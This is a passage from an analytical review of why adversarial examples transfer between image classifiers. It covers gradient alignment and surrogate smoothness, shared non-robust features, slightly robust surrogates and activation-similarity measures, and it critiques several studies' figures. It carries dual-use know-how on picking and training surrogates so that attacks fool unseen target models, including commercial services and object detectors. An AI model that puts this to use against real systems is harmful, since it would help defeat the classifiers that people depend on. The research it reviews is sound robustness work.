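| Ordinary | 0.141 | 42.3% | 71.4% |
| Label smoothing | 0.047 | 28.6% | 44.8% |
| Penalty on the loss gradient | 0.139 | 55.6% | 93.2% |
| Penalty on the output gradient | 0.185 | 65.8% | 91.3% |
| SAM | 0.196 | 64.3% | 94.1% |
| SAM and output-gradient penalty | 0.219 | 70.1% | 96.6% |

Penalizing the loss gradient made the surrogate much smoother and left the alignment practically unchanged. Success at 8/255 rose by more than 20 percentage points, a gain that alignment at the original image can't account for. Smoothness isn't enough on its own either, since transfer fell with label smoothing, which also made the surrogate smoother but reduced the alignment by two thirds.

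An alignment of 0.141 can be enough for substantial transfer. A random direction in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically has a cosine of about 0.018 with any given gradient, so 0.141 is far above chance. By the first-order formula, a step along the surrogate's gradient raises the target's loss as much as a step about a seventh as long along the target's own gradient. Even a very small step along the target's own gradient is often enough to fool an ordinary network, so a step along the surrogate's gradient can fool it too without being very large.

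The best penalty depends on the dataset. SAM did better than the loss-gradient penalty in 23 of 24 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and worse in 21 of 24 on ImageNette. Combining SAM with an input penalty worked well on both. Against a MobileNetV2 on ImageNette at 8/255, SAM with the loss-gradient penalty raised untargeted success from 18.3% to 78.5% and targeted success from 4.2% to 46.5%.

Vision transformers trained with SAM were also better surrogates than the standard versions. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, SAM training raised untargeted success against six target models from 24–50% to 41–75%, while the surrogate's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 80.2%. This comparison is less clean than the others because the standard version was pretrained on a larger data set and then trained on strongly augmented images, while the SAM version was trained only on ImageNet. SAM may therefore not explain all of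 the improvement.

### How well the two quantities fit the results

Zhang and colleagues then correlated attack success with four properties of their surrogates, separately for each target model and budget. The surrogate's accuracy had almost no relation to its success. Correlations with fooling probability, the rate at which the attack fools the surrogate itself, lay between −0.16 and 0.20. Smoothness and alignment predicted success much better. Each cell below gives the figures for budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, in that order.

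| Target model | Correlation with smoothness | Correlation with alignment | $R^2$, smoothness and alignment | $R^2$, all four properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| ResNet-50 | 0.54 / 0.66 / 0.75 | 0.91 / 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.91 / 0.89 / 0.88 | 0.94 / 0.89 / 0.89 |
| VGG-16 | 0.61 / 0.70 / 0.77 | 0.92 / 0.88 / 0.82 | 0.92 / 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.93 / 0.91 / 0.91 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.48 / 0.63 / 0.73 | 0.86 / 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.87 / 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.91 / 0.84 / 0.85 |
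| DenseNet-121 | 0.42 / 0.58 / 0.70 | 0.88 / 0.71 / 0.59 | 0.88 / 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.93 / 0.82 / 0.80 |
| **ImageNette** | | | | |
| VGG-16 | 0.41 / 0.47 / 0.52 | 0.86 / 0.83 / 0.76 | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.78 | 0.87 / 0.85 / 0.80 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.46 / 0.50 / 0.49 | 0.86 / 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.82 / 0.84 / 0.83 | 0.85 / 0.85 / 0.87 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.50 / 0.58 / 0.63 | 0.79 / 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.72 / 0.74 / 0.80 | 0.75 / 0.75 / 0.83 |
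| Xception | 0.50 / 0.57 / 0.62 | 0.75 / 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.69 / 0.70 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.71 / 0.78 |

(The positive correlations with smoothness presumably mean that smoother surrogates did better, even though a smoother model has a smaller eigenvalue.)

On CIFAR-10, alignment mattered less and smoothness more as the budget grew. Against DenseNet-121, alignment alone would give an $R^2$ (its squared correlation with transfer) of 0.77 at the smallest budget and 0.34 at the largest. Adding smoothness raised these to 0.88 and 0.77. One would expect this from a linear approximation, which becomes less accurate with distance. The pattern was much weaker on ImageNette, where for three of the four target models the correlation with alignment hardly changed as the budget grew.

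Each regression holds the target model, the budget and the attack fixed, so the high $R^2$ values can't be explained by some targets being easier to fool or some budgets being larger. Alignment and smoothness therefore have a better claim to be useful than most measures. But Zhang and colleagues fitted and assessed the regressions on the same surrogates. The surrogates for each data set shared one architecture, and many differed only in the strength of a penalty or in the random seed. A high $R^2$ among such similar models doesn't show that the formula could predict whether a DenseNet or a vision transformer would be the better surrogate.

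The low correlations with accuracy and fooling probability are partly a result of the design. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept both at acceptable levels, for example by excluding gradient penalties strong enough to push accuracy below 90%, so both varied too little to explain much.

In some of their other results, the surrogate with higher alignment appears to transfer less well. Against a target model trained with Mixup, an ordinary surrogate had an alignment of only 0.038, while a surrogate also trained with Mixup had one of 0.160. Yet in a separate test of transfer to a Mixup-trained target, the ordinary surrogate succeeded on 69.3% of untargeted attacks and 37.5% of targeted ones, against 54.4% and 15.8% for the Mixup surrogate. This comparison assumes that Mixup was equally strong in both tests, which Zhang and colleagues do not specify. The Mixup surrogate probably transferred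 less well because Mixup mostly made the CIFAR-10 surrogates less smooth.

Training the surrogate in the same way as the target did help when the target was defended. Against a target given mild adversarial training, with a budget of 0.05, a surrogate with the same training reached 69.6% and an ordinary surrogate only 22.5%.

### What a gradient at one point leaves out

A gradient describes the loss at a single point, but an attack moves the image away from that point. If the target model's curvature is at most $\sigma$ along the attack's path, the first-order formula can be wrong by up to $\frac{1}{2}\sigma e^2$. In the earlier example, with a step of 0.5 and a predicted rise of 0.5, a curvature of 8 could produce an error of 1, twice the predicted rise. The gradient can also contain fine detail that matters only very close to the image, which is why transfer improved when Wu and colleagues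 averaged the surrogate's gradient over noisy copies.

Iterative attacks add another complication, because they follow the surrogate's gradient at each new point. If each step has length $\alpha$ and the $t$-th begins at $x_t$, then the target model's loss changes by about

$$\Delta L_t \approx \alpha \sum_{t} \|g(x_t)\|\cos\varphi(x_t)$$

Gradient alignment at the original image determines only the first term in the sum along the attack's path. The gradient of a smooth surrogate changes direction little, so a direction that is useful at the start tends to stay useful. On a rough surrogate, the attack soon follows changes in direction that the target model's gradient may not share. Adding up the terms along the whole path would predict transfer better, but anyone able to compute them could simply run the altered image through the target model.

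The linear formula also implies that a transfer attack can never do more damage than a direct one, since a cosine can't exceed 1. Demontis and colleagues found exceptions in a related setting, where the attacker alters training data instead of the input. Some attacks prepared on a surrogate did more damage than attacks prepared on the target model itself, probably because the surrogate's smoother loss led the search to a better solution. They note that researchers have seen the same effect with adversarial examples.

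Random forests have no useful gradient, so alignment with them is undefined, but transferred attacks can still fool them. In the digits experiment, examples crafted on most of the other models fooled them at small budgets. One decision tree checked whether a pixel value was above 0.002, and the attack had moved that value from 0 to 0.028. The attack changed nearly every pixel a little, so it was likely to cross a similar threshold in every tree. On the Android data, where the attack could add only a few features to each app, the forests were much harder to fool.

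Gradient alignment is quick to compute with access to both models, but it requires the target model's gradient, which Demontis and colleagues acknowledge an attacker can't measure in a realistic setting. They recommend using a simple, strongly regularized surrogate, because such models were better aligned with the target models on average. Smoothness is more practical for an attacker to measure because it requires only the surrogate.

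Zhang and colleagues tried to get around the problem by comparing surrogates with one another. SAM surrogates aligned better than ordinary ones with models trained by every other method they tried, so they expected SAM surrogates to align better with unknown target models too. They justified this step with the triangle inequality, which does hold for angles but gives very little information when the angles are this wide. If one surrogate is 82 degrees from the target model and 60 degrees from a second surrogate, the second could be anywhere from 22 to 142 degrees from the target. Their later measurements on VGG-16 supported the expectation about SAM, but the inequality could not have guaranteed it.

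### Choosing surrogates that differ from one another

An attacker who uses several surrogates can also compare their gradients without the target model. The first-order formula suggests that the surrogates should differ. Suppose that two surrogates each have alignment $\rho$ with the target model and alignment $c$ with each other. Scaling both gradients to length 1 and adding them gives a direction whose cosine with the target model's gradient is

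$$\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+c}}$$

With $\rho$ at 0.14, two nearly identical surrogates ($c = 0.9$) raise the alignment to only 0.144, while two very different ones ($c = 0.1$) raise it to 0.189. The parts of the gradients specific to one model partly cancel, and the part shared with the target model adds up.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, use gradient alignment to choose surrogates for designing a surface pattern that hides an object from object detectors. They compute the cosine between the gradients of every pair of candidate detectors on a sample of images, then use a greedy algorithm to pick the most diverse set. But they warn against too much diversity. When they replaced the surrogates of an existing ensemble attack with a very dissimilar set, the attack transferred less well than one that used a single surrogate. They attribute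 this to conflicting gradients, which are hard to reconcile because a physical pattern has fewer adjustable values than a digital image. Their method therefore realigns conflicting gradients before combining them.

Another possible reason for caution is that the formula assumes every surrogate is equally well aligned with the target model. If a detector's gradients are unlike those of every other candidate, they may also be unlike the target model's, in which case adding the detector would do more harm than good. An attacker can't tell a usefully different surrogate from an irrelevant one by comparing surrogates only with each other.

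### Comparing defences whose gradients are unavailable

Some defences clean an image before it reaches the classifier, for example by compressing it or by adding noise and then removing the noise with a generative model. These steps can be random or have no usable gradient, so cosine similarity between gradients is hard to apply. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* introduces Adversarial Sensitivity Maps (AdvSMs) to measure how similar such defences are, and reports that defences of the same type have aligned maps.

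Adversarial examples also transferred between defences of the same type. A simple version of PGD, which averages over the surrogate's random steps, succeeded 80.4% of the time on average across a range of cleaning methods at a perturbation budget of 4/255. The surrogate and the target used the same classifier after the cleaning step, which should make transfer easier. But this does not fully explain the result, because attacks made on weak cleaning methods transferred poorly to the stronger ones based on generative models.

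To compare target models that differ in robustness, the study divides the transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the same target. Demontis and colleagues' error ratio also removes the target's own sensitivity, leaving a measure closer to a property of the surrogate and target as a pair. Within the same types of defence, maps are aligned and transfer is high, which suggests that the maps capture something relevant. An attacker choosing a surrogate from several defences of one type would also need evidence that attacks transfer best from the one whose map is closest to the target's.

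## Do models that rely on the same features share adversarial examples?

Gradient alignment measures how similarly two models respond to a small change in an image, but it doesn't explain why separately trained networks should respond alike. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute this to the training data. A network learns to use any feature that helps it predict the label, including non-robust features as well as features such as ears and tails. Two networks trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses those features will make both networks misclassify the image.

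In their formal version, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it meets the first condition below and robustly useful if it also meets the second:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

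where $\delta$ ranges over the perturbations within the budget. A useful non-robust feature meets only the first condition. Suppose a faint fur texture averages 0.5 on dogs (+1) and −0.5 on cats (−1). If the budget lets an attacker shift it by 1, the worst-case average is −0.5, and the texture now points to the wrong animal. If the shape of the ears is equally predictive but the attacker can shift it by only 0.1, it keeps an average of 0.4.

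### Training on images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations contain such predictive patterns. On CIFAR-10, the experiment went as follows.

1. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50.
2. They assigned a new label to every training image. In one version they drew it at random, and in the other they used the next class in the list, so that every cat became a "deer".
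3. They altered each image with a targeted attack on the ResNet-50, aiming for the new label. The attack took 100 steps and could move the image a straight-line distance of at most 0.5, so to a person a cat still looked like a cat.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on the altered images and their new labels.
5. They tested that network on unaltered test images with the right labels.

They repeated the experiment on nine groups of animals from ImageNet, with a budget of 3.

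| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels shifted by one class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative. In that version, the network was trained without any correctly labelled images, and every robust feature pointed to the wrong class. It still classified 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the ResNet-50's weights, training on them would not have helped a new network classify ordinary photographs.

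A control supports this reading. When Ilyas and colleagues made the shifted-label images with an adversarially trained network, a new network trained on them got only 5.8% of the test images right. It gave the shifted label 65.5% of the time, so it had learned to match visible content to the shifted label, calling cats "deer". A network trained on images made with the ordinary network gave the shifted label 16.2% of the time. The random-label result is slightly harder to interpret, because the perturbations can also slightly strengthen robust features of the new class.

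### Which architectures learn from another model's perturbations

To connect this to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted-label images made with the ResNet-50. For each architecture, they compared the resulting test accuracy with how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture. The architectures that had learned more from the perturbations were also easier to fool. The pattern held for targeted attacks too.

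With only five architectures, two unrelated rankings would match exactly or differ by one swap of neighbours about 4% of the time. The comparison also can't separate shared features from a general ability to learn from difficult data, which might make an architecture more sensitive to faint patterns. Finally, it varies the target model and keeps the surrogate fixed, whereas an attacker has to choose among surrogates for a fixed target.

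Ilyas and colleagues report that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial perturbations designed not to transfer and found that a network could not learn a good classifier from them. This supports the link between transfer and useful features, but it also shows, as Ilyas and colleagues accept, that some adversarial examples do not depend on useful features. The two linear classifiers in the section on accuracy are a simple case, because the 100 pixel values that made each of them easy to fool had no predictive value.

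### The same feature can lead to different mistakes

Two models can rely on the same feature and still predict different labels from it. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2023), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, therefore separate two kinds of transfer. In a "same mistake", the target model gives the surrogate's wrong label, and in a "different mistake" it gives another wrong label. On three sets of small images with ten classes each (Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10), they found that same mistakes were more common, but that different mistakes made up a non-trivial share. They present evidence that different mistakes occur when the models use the non-robust features in the adversarial example differently.

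For example, suppose dogs and foxes share a non-robust feature whose strength, $p$, is 0 in a certain photograph of a cat. Both models use this feature to rule out cats, and they rely mainly on other features to tell dogs from foxes.

| Label | Surrogate's score | Target model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | $1 - p$ | $1 - p$ |
| Dog | $0.8p$ | $0.5p$ |
| Fox | $0.5p$ | $0.8p$ |

Both models classify the original photograph as "cat". If the attack raises $p$ to 1, the surrogate's label changes to "dog" and the target model's to "fox". To transfer, an untargeted attack requires only that both models use the feature as evidence against the correct label, but a targeted attack also requires them to associate the feature with the same wrong label.

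When a model gives one label per image, the matching rate is $s$, the share of images given the surrogate's wrong label. The misclassification rate is $s + d$, where $d$ is the share given a different wrong label. If $s$ rises and $d$ falls by more, the matching rate rises while the misclassification rate falls. Pretraining had this effect in Mao and colleagues' study of commercial services. If each service had given a single label, the average rates would imply that $d$ fell from 9.3% to 5.5%, and that the share of misclassified images given the surrogate's wrong label rose from 38% to 58%.

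Pretrained surrogates may thus have exploited fewer of the services' features, but ones that the services associated with the same classes as the surrogates did. This explanation is tentative: the services returned several labels per image, so the subtraction is approximate, and nobody has examined which features the services use.

The balance between the two kinds of mistake probably also depends on the number of classes. With ten classes, a target model that picked a wrong label at random would pick the same wrong label as the surrogate one time in nine, but it would almost never do so with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

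### Slightly robust surrogates

If adversarial training discourages a network from using non-robust features, it should affect how well the network works as a surrogate. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested this with ResNet-50s trained to resist perturbations of different Euclidean (L2) lengths. They used a strong 300-step attack to alter 1,000 ImageNet photographs, aiming to have each classified under a randomly chosen wrong label while changing no pixel value by more than 16/255.

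Surrogates with a training budget of 0.1 were much better than ordinary ones. These networks were only very slightly robust, since the attack could move an image by up to about 24 (with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1), more than 200 times the training budget. Targeted success against convolutional target models peaked at about this budget and fell at larger ones, while the best budget against the vision transformers was larger.

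Springer and colleagues also tested whether the attacks transferred the surrogate's features or only its label. They took 990 starting images and 10 reference images, all from different classes. They altered each starting image so that activations in the surrogate's penultimate layer, just before the classification layer, resembled those for a reference image. They then measured the cosine similarity between the target model's activations for the two images. Some of the results are below, for surrogates with training budgets of 0, 0.1 and 1, in that order.

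| Target model | Targeted success | Cosine of activations |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 v2 | 15.3% / 64.5% / 59.5% | 0.284 / 0.497 / 0.484 |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% / 78.8% / 62.4% | 0.333 / 0.528 / 0.486 |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% / 84.0% / 67.0% | 0.672 / 0.726 / 0.679 |
| NASNet-Large | 60.3% / 81.6% / 58.3% | 0.356 / 0.541 / 0.437 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 3.9% / 33.4% / 36.0% | 0.066 / 0.195 / 0.203 |
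| CLIP, trained to match images with text | 0.4% / 11.2% / 26.7% | 0.529 / 0.585 / 0.613 |

Even a network similar in design to the surrogate was hard to fool with ordinary training. The ResNet-50 v2 gave the chosen label on 15.3% of images, whereas DenseNet-121, which has a different design, gave it on 77.9%. Springer and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks often share few features, even when their designs are similar, but that a slightly robust network shares features with all of them. They suggest that at higher training budgets the network ignores many of the non-robust features that ordinary target models rely on, so its perturbations leave those features unchanged. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) makes the related argument that non-robust features respond to the same underlying patterns as more robust ones.

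For eight of the ten target models in the main comparison, the cosine ranked the three surrogates in the same order as targeted success did. The exceptions were DenseNet-121 and NASNet-Large, where the surrogate with a training budget of 1 had a higher cosine than the ordinary one but less targeted success. The cosine isn't comparable across target models. CLIP scored 0.529 with the ordinary surrogate, probably because CLIP's activations for any two images are fairly similar, but attacks from that surrogate almost never produced the chosen label.

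The experiment is also not fully independent of transfer, because using one network to alter an image and measuring the effect on another is a transfer attack on activations instead of labels. A surrogate with smoother gradients would do better at both kinds of attack, even if it used the same features as before, and Zhang and colleagues partly attribute the same rise and fall to smoothness.

Springer and colleagues found, however, that adversarial examples from ordinary surrogates did not transfer to target models that had themselves been adversarially trained with a budget of 3. Against these targets, transfer success increased with the surrogate's robustness. This result fits the shared-feature explanation well, because a robust target model no longer uses the patterns that an ordinary surrogate's perturbation reverses.

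### Do robust models learn the same features?

In *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) argued for the stronger claim that adversarial training leads networks to similar internal activations whatever their architecture. Their evidence came from convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) repeated the comparison in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, using four measures of similarity and two more data sets. On ImageNet, activations became more similar as robustness increased. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only one of the four measures correlated significantly with robustness.

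The results were more consistent for inverted images, which show more directly what a network uses. Klabunde and colleagues made each one by altering an image until one network's activations matched those for a reference image of a different class. This adds the features that the network uses and leaves out much of what it ignores. If a second network also responds similarly to the inverted and reference images, the two networks probably rely on similar features. This similarity between networks increased with robustness on all three data sets. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) likewise found that adversarially trained ResNets and VGG networks on CIFAR-10 came to ignore largely the same changes to an image.

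Yet robust networks agreed less in their answers on ordinary images as robustness rose. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final classification layer, and retraining that layer made the networks' answers more alike. Robust networks on ImageNet therefore seem to compute similar features but use them differently, which Waseda and colleagues propose as the cause of different mistakes. If so, robust surrogates should improve untargeted transfer between robust models more reliably than targeted transfer, but establishing this would require attacking the models as well as comparing their activations and answers.

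### Why two large studies of robust surrogates disagree

Two studies from late 2025 appear to conflict. Awad and colleagues report that adversarially trained models make better surrogates, whereas *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* found no consistent correlation between a defended surrogate's robustness and how well its attacks transfer. Both studies used untargeted attacks. The table gives the average drop in the target models' accuracy, in percentage points. The first column, calculated from Awad and colleagues' results, is accuracy on unaltered images minus accuracy under attack. The other two columns come from the trade-off study and are for a defended surrogate of median robustness.

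| Surrogate and target model | ImageNet, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary against ordinary | 45.4 | 71.4 | 33.2 |
| Robust against ordinary | 51.7 | 20.9 | 8.2 |
| Ordinary against robust | 16.2 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Robust against robust | 51.2 | 9.0 | 4.2 |

Both studies found that robust surrogates do better on average against robust target models. Their results differ for ordinary target models, probably largely because the surrogates counted as robust were not equally robust. Awad and colleagues trained their models with a maximum-norm budget of 2/255 and attacked at eight times that budget. Under a direct attack at only 4/255, their robust surrogates kept between 7% and 14% accuracy. The trade-off study took its defended models from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, and attacked them at the budgets RobustBench uses to test them. Its surrogates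 were therefore much more robust relative to the attack, and Springer and colleagues saw transfer to ordinary models decline in that range.

The same difference explains why robust target models lost 51 points in one study and 9 or fewer in the other. At 16/255, the target models in the first study had little protection left. Awad and colleagues consider transfer between robust models stronger than transfer from robust to ordinary ones because it left the target models less accurate, but both groups lost about the same number of points. Accuracy fell from 64.3% to 13.2% in the robust target models and from 78.3% to 26.6% in the ordinary ones.

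The choice of models also matters. Awad and colleagues trained each of four small architectures with and without adversarial training, whereas the trade-off study's defended and undefended surrogates differed in architecture and many other respects. For all four architectures, the robust version was the better surrogate against all eight robust targets. It was also better in 27 of 32 comparisons against ordinary targets. Four of the five exceptions involved closely related architectures, such as DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201, which suggests that ordinary networks of related design can share features that adversarial training removes.

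The choice of attack also matters. Most of the nine attacks in the trade-off study transferred poorly from defended surrogates to ordinary CIFAR-10 models, but LGV lowered those models' accuracy by 86 points with the median surrogate. LGV continues to train the surrogate at a high learning rate. The study suggests that this extra training removes the surrogate's robustness, so LGV may no longer have been attacking with a robust surrogate.

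The trade-off study's correlations, mentioned in the section on decision boundaries, compare only defended surrogates, tested against defended target models. They therefore leave out the large step from undefended to defended models. A linear correlation could also miss a rise followed by a fall.

### Can shared features define similarity?

The feature account has an advantage over the pointwise version of the boundary account because it can be tested, while the pointwise version is true by definition. The feature account led to the risky prediction that a network could learn to classify ordinary photographs by training on another network's adversarial perturbations, and the prediction held. Shared features are a well-supported cause of transfer, though probably not the only one. They are harder to use as a definition of similarity.

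It is hard to decide whether two models rely on the same features, because the formal definition of a feature admits any function of the image. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that, under their definition, some combinations of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one qualify as useful non-robust features. Two networks never have exactly the same functions, so measuring their overlap requires deciding how close two functions must be to count as the same, and how much weight to give each.

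Researchers also infer feature use mostly from experiments that an attacker can't run. Inverted images and the activation test of Springer and colleagues both require the target model's activations. Awad and colleagues compared features using integrated gradients, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a model's answer. They found that an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and background. That comparison requires the target model's gradients, and a few pictures aren't enough to rank surrogates.

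The retraining test of Ilyas and colleagues comes closest to a measure that an attacker could use before the attack, because it needs the target model's architecture and similar training data but not its parameters. For each candidate surrogate, the attacker would create a relabelled training set, train the target's architecture on it and record the test accuracy. But an attacker with this information could instead train one ordinary network with the target's architecture and test every surrogate's adversarial examples on it. This would take far less computation and measure transfer directly.

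## Does similarity of internal activations predict transfer?

A network's activations are the numbers its units produce for a given input. Matching two networks feature by feature is hard, but anyone with access to both can run the same images through them and compare the activations. If images with similar activations in one network also have similar activations in the other, the networks may rely on much the same features and so share adversarial examples. Most tests of this idea use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares whole layers.

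### What CKA measures

To compare one layer from each network, a researcher runs the same $N$ inputs through both and records the activations as the rows of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$. The researcher then subtracts each column's average and multiplies each matrix by its own transpose, which gives two tables, $K = XX^\top$ and $M = YY^\top$. The entry for inputs $i$ and $j$ in $K$ is large and positive if the first network's activations for both inputs differ from the average in the same way. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, use the linear version of CKA:

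$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KM)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KK)\,\mathrm{tr}(MM)}}$$

This is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers. It is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if no activation in one network is correlated with any activation in the other.

Both tables have $N$ rows and $N$ columns, so the layers can differ in width. Rotating or reflecting a layer's activations, reordering its units, multiplying all its activations by one constant, or adding a constant to any unit doesn't change the score, but stretching some directions more than others does. CKA is also symmetric, so swapping the two layers gives the same score. An attacker usually can't compute CKA because it requires the target model's activations.

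### Networks that CKA misjudges

Suppose each of two networks computes two features. They share the first, $u$, which has a variance of 100. The second feature is $v$ in one network and $w$ in the other, each with a variance of 1, and $u$, $v$ and $w$ are independent. In terms of covariances, the numerator of CKA is $100^2$ and each network contributes $\sqrt{100^2 + 1^2}$ to the denominator, so

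$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{100^2}{100^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.9999$$

If each network's classifier reads only its second feature and answers "cat" when it is positive and "dog" when it is negative, the two classifiers agree on half of all images, which is chance level. A perturbation that reverses the sign of $v$ need not affect $w$. This difference barely lowers the CKA score, because a feature's weight in the score grows with the square of its variance, so $u$ counts 10,000 times as much as $v$. Non-robust features could well be low-variance features like $v$, because moving an activation by 1 shifts $v$ by a full standard deviation but $u$ by only a tenth of one.

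CKA can also be close to 0 for two networks that compute the same function. Suppose one network computes two uncorrelated features, $u$ and $v$, and $u$ has 100 times the variance of $v$. The other network computes $u$ and $100v$, then divides the second feature by 100 in its final layer. The linear CKA score of these layers is about 0.02, yet every adversarial example made on one network transfers to the other because their outputs are identical.

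Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues prove the general version in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025). If one network's activations are an invertible linear transformation of another's, and its final layer undoes that transformation, then any change to the input has the same effect on both outputs. Similar activations are therefore not necessary for transfer, and the first example shows that they are not sufficient. Similarity could still help predict transfer if real networks rarely resemble these examples.

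### Twenty convolutional networks and fourteen attacks

In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) tested whether similarity of internal activations predicts transfer. They used 20 publicly available convolutional networks, ranging from AlexNet and SqueezeNet to a large RegNet. They made adversarial examples on each network with 14 attacks (nine algorithms, five of them in both targeted and untargeted versions) and tested the examples on the other 19.

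Each pair of networks was compared by computing CKA between every layer of one and every layer of the other. Scores for pairs of layers ranged from 0.02 to 0.99, but the overall scores for pairs of networks lay between 0.32 and 0.57, with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The most similar pair was SqueezeNet and MNASNet, two small networks designed for mobile devices. The least similar pair was VGG-11 and DenseNet-201. Scores tended to be lower when the two networks had very different numbers of layers.

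The range is narrow partly because of the method. The overall score appears to average all pairs of layers, including the first layer of one network with the last layer of the other. Even a network compared with itself would usually score well below 1 on such an average. Klause and Bunzel also found that DataParallel scored highest of all layer types, and attributed this to its position at the start of every network. It is doubtful that DataParallel should count as a layer, because in PyTorch, the software library that supplies these networks, it is a wrapper around the whole network. Its recorded activations are therefore probably the network's final outputs.

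To concentrate on comparable layers, they introduced Diagonal Box Similarity (DBS). Imagine the CKA scores as a grid, with the layers of one network down the side and those of the other along the top. DBS follows the diagonal from the pair of first layers to the pair of last layers and averages the scores close to it:

$$\mathrm{DBS} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{(i,j)\in U} |S_{ij}|$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the CKA score of layers $i$ and $j$, and $U$ contains every cell within $r$ rows and columns of a point on the diagonal. After trying 19 box sizes, they chose 5 by inspecting the resulting maps. DBS then ranged from 0.40 to 0.75, and networks from the same family, such as the ResNets, scored high with each other.

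Neither CKA nor DBS was consistently related to transfer. Klause and Bunzel used each network in turn as the surrogate and, for each attack, computed four kinds of correlation between its similarity to the other 19 networks and its success rate against them. Similarity had some relation to transfer when the surrogate was AlexNet, a VGG network or a DenseNet, but none when it was a ResNet or a RegNet. No attack had a consistent correlation across surrogates. AlexNet had some of the highest coefficients, but its success rates differed by only seven percentage points across target models. The DBS results were broadly similar to the CKA results but fluctuated more.

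Even the weak correlations may be partly due to chance. Klause and Bunzel discarded the sign of every coefficient, so a surrogate that did better against *less* similar networks counted as evidence of a relation. The ordinary correlation between two unrelated lists of 19 numbers has an average size of about 0.19, and its size exceeds 0.46 about one time in 20. With 20 surrogates and 14 attacks, about 14 of the 280 coefficients would be that large by chance.

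This comparison, like the comparison of architectures by Ilyas and colleagues, keeps the surrogate fixed and varies the target, so differences in how vulnerable the targets are can hide any effect of similarity.

### Were the successes counted correctly?

Klause and Bunzel do not state their data set, perturbation budget or rule for counting a success, and some of their rates are hard to accept as transfer rates. Direct attacks succeeded about 87% of the time on average, but ten of the 14 transferred attacks averaged more than that, and eight averaged between 92% and 94%. An attack can occasionally work better on another network than on the one it was made for, but it would be very strange if most attacks did.

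The attacks also ranked in an unusual order. Those that search for the smallest change that fools the surrogate were among the best, although they usually transfer poorly because they stop just past its decision boundary. Untargeted PGD had the lowest average, 46%. Targeted PGD averaged 75%, even though it normally transfers less well than the untargeted version.

These results would make sense if the figures for transferred attacks were the share of images that the target model still classified *correctly*. The smallest perturbations would then leave accuracy almost intact at 92% to 94%, and untargeted PGD would reduce it the most. The ranking of the target models also fits, since the large RegNet, ResNet-152 and ResNet-101 have the highest rates and AlexNet and SqueezeNet have the lowest, much as in a ranking by ordinary accuracy. This is only an inference, but if it is right, the study's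 conclusion that larger networks are more vulnerable to transferred attacks is backwards. The correlations would be just as weak, because replacing a success rate with 100% minus that rate changes only their sign, which the analysis ignored.

Other figures are inconsistent too. The text gives rates for untargeted PGD ranging from 75% on AlexNet to 92% on the large RegNet, which is impossible if the average over all networks is 46%. The rates listed by attack average about 85%, and those listed by target model average about 80%, although both lists should summarize the same results.

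### The decision tree

Klause and Bunzel's most positive result comes from a decision tree, a program that predicts a number through a series of yes-or-no tests on its inputs. The tree predicted the success rate of attacks transferred from one network to another, using the two networks' similarity score and the number of layers in each. They trained it on a random 80% of the data and tested it on the rest, counting a prediction as accurate if it was within one percentage point of the actual rate. The table gives some of the results. The middle column compares the tree's squared error with that of always guessing the average success rate in the training data.

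| Attacks | Reduction in squared error | Predictions within one point |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, targeted | 99% | 96% |
| Black-box, untargeted | 95% | 74% |
| Carlini and Wagner, targeted | 98% | 91% |
| Carlini and Wagner, untargeted | 94% | 71% |
| FGSM, targeted | 69% | 28% |
| FGSM, untargeted | −126% | 3% |
| All, targeted | −2% | 8% |
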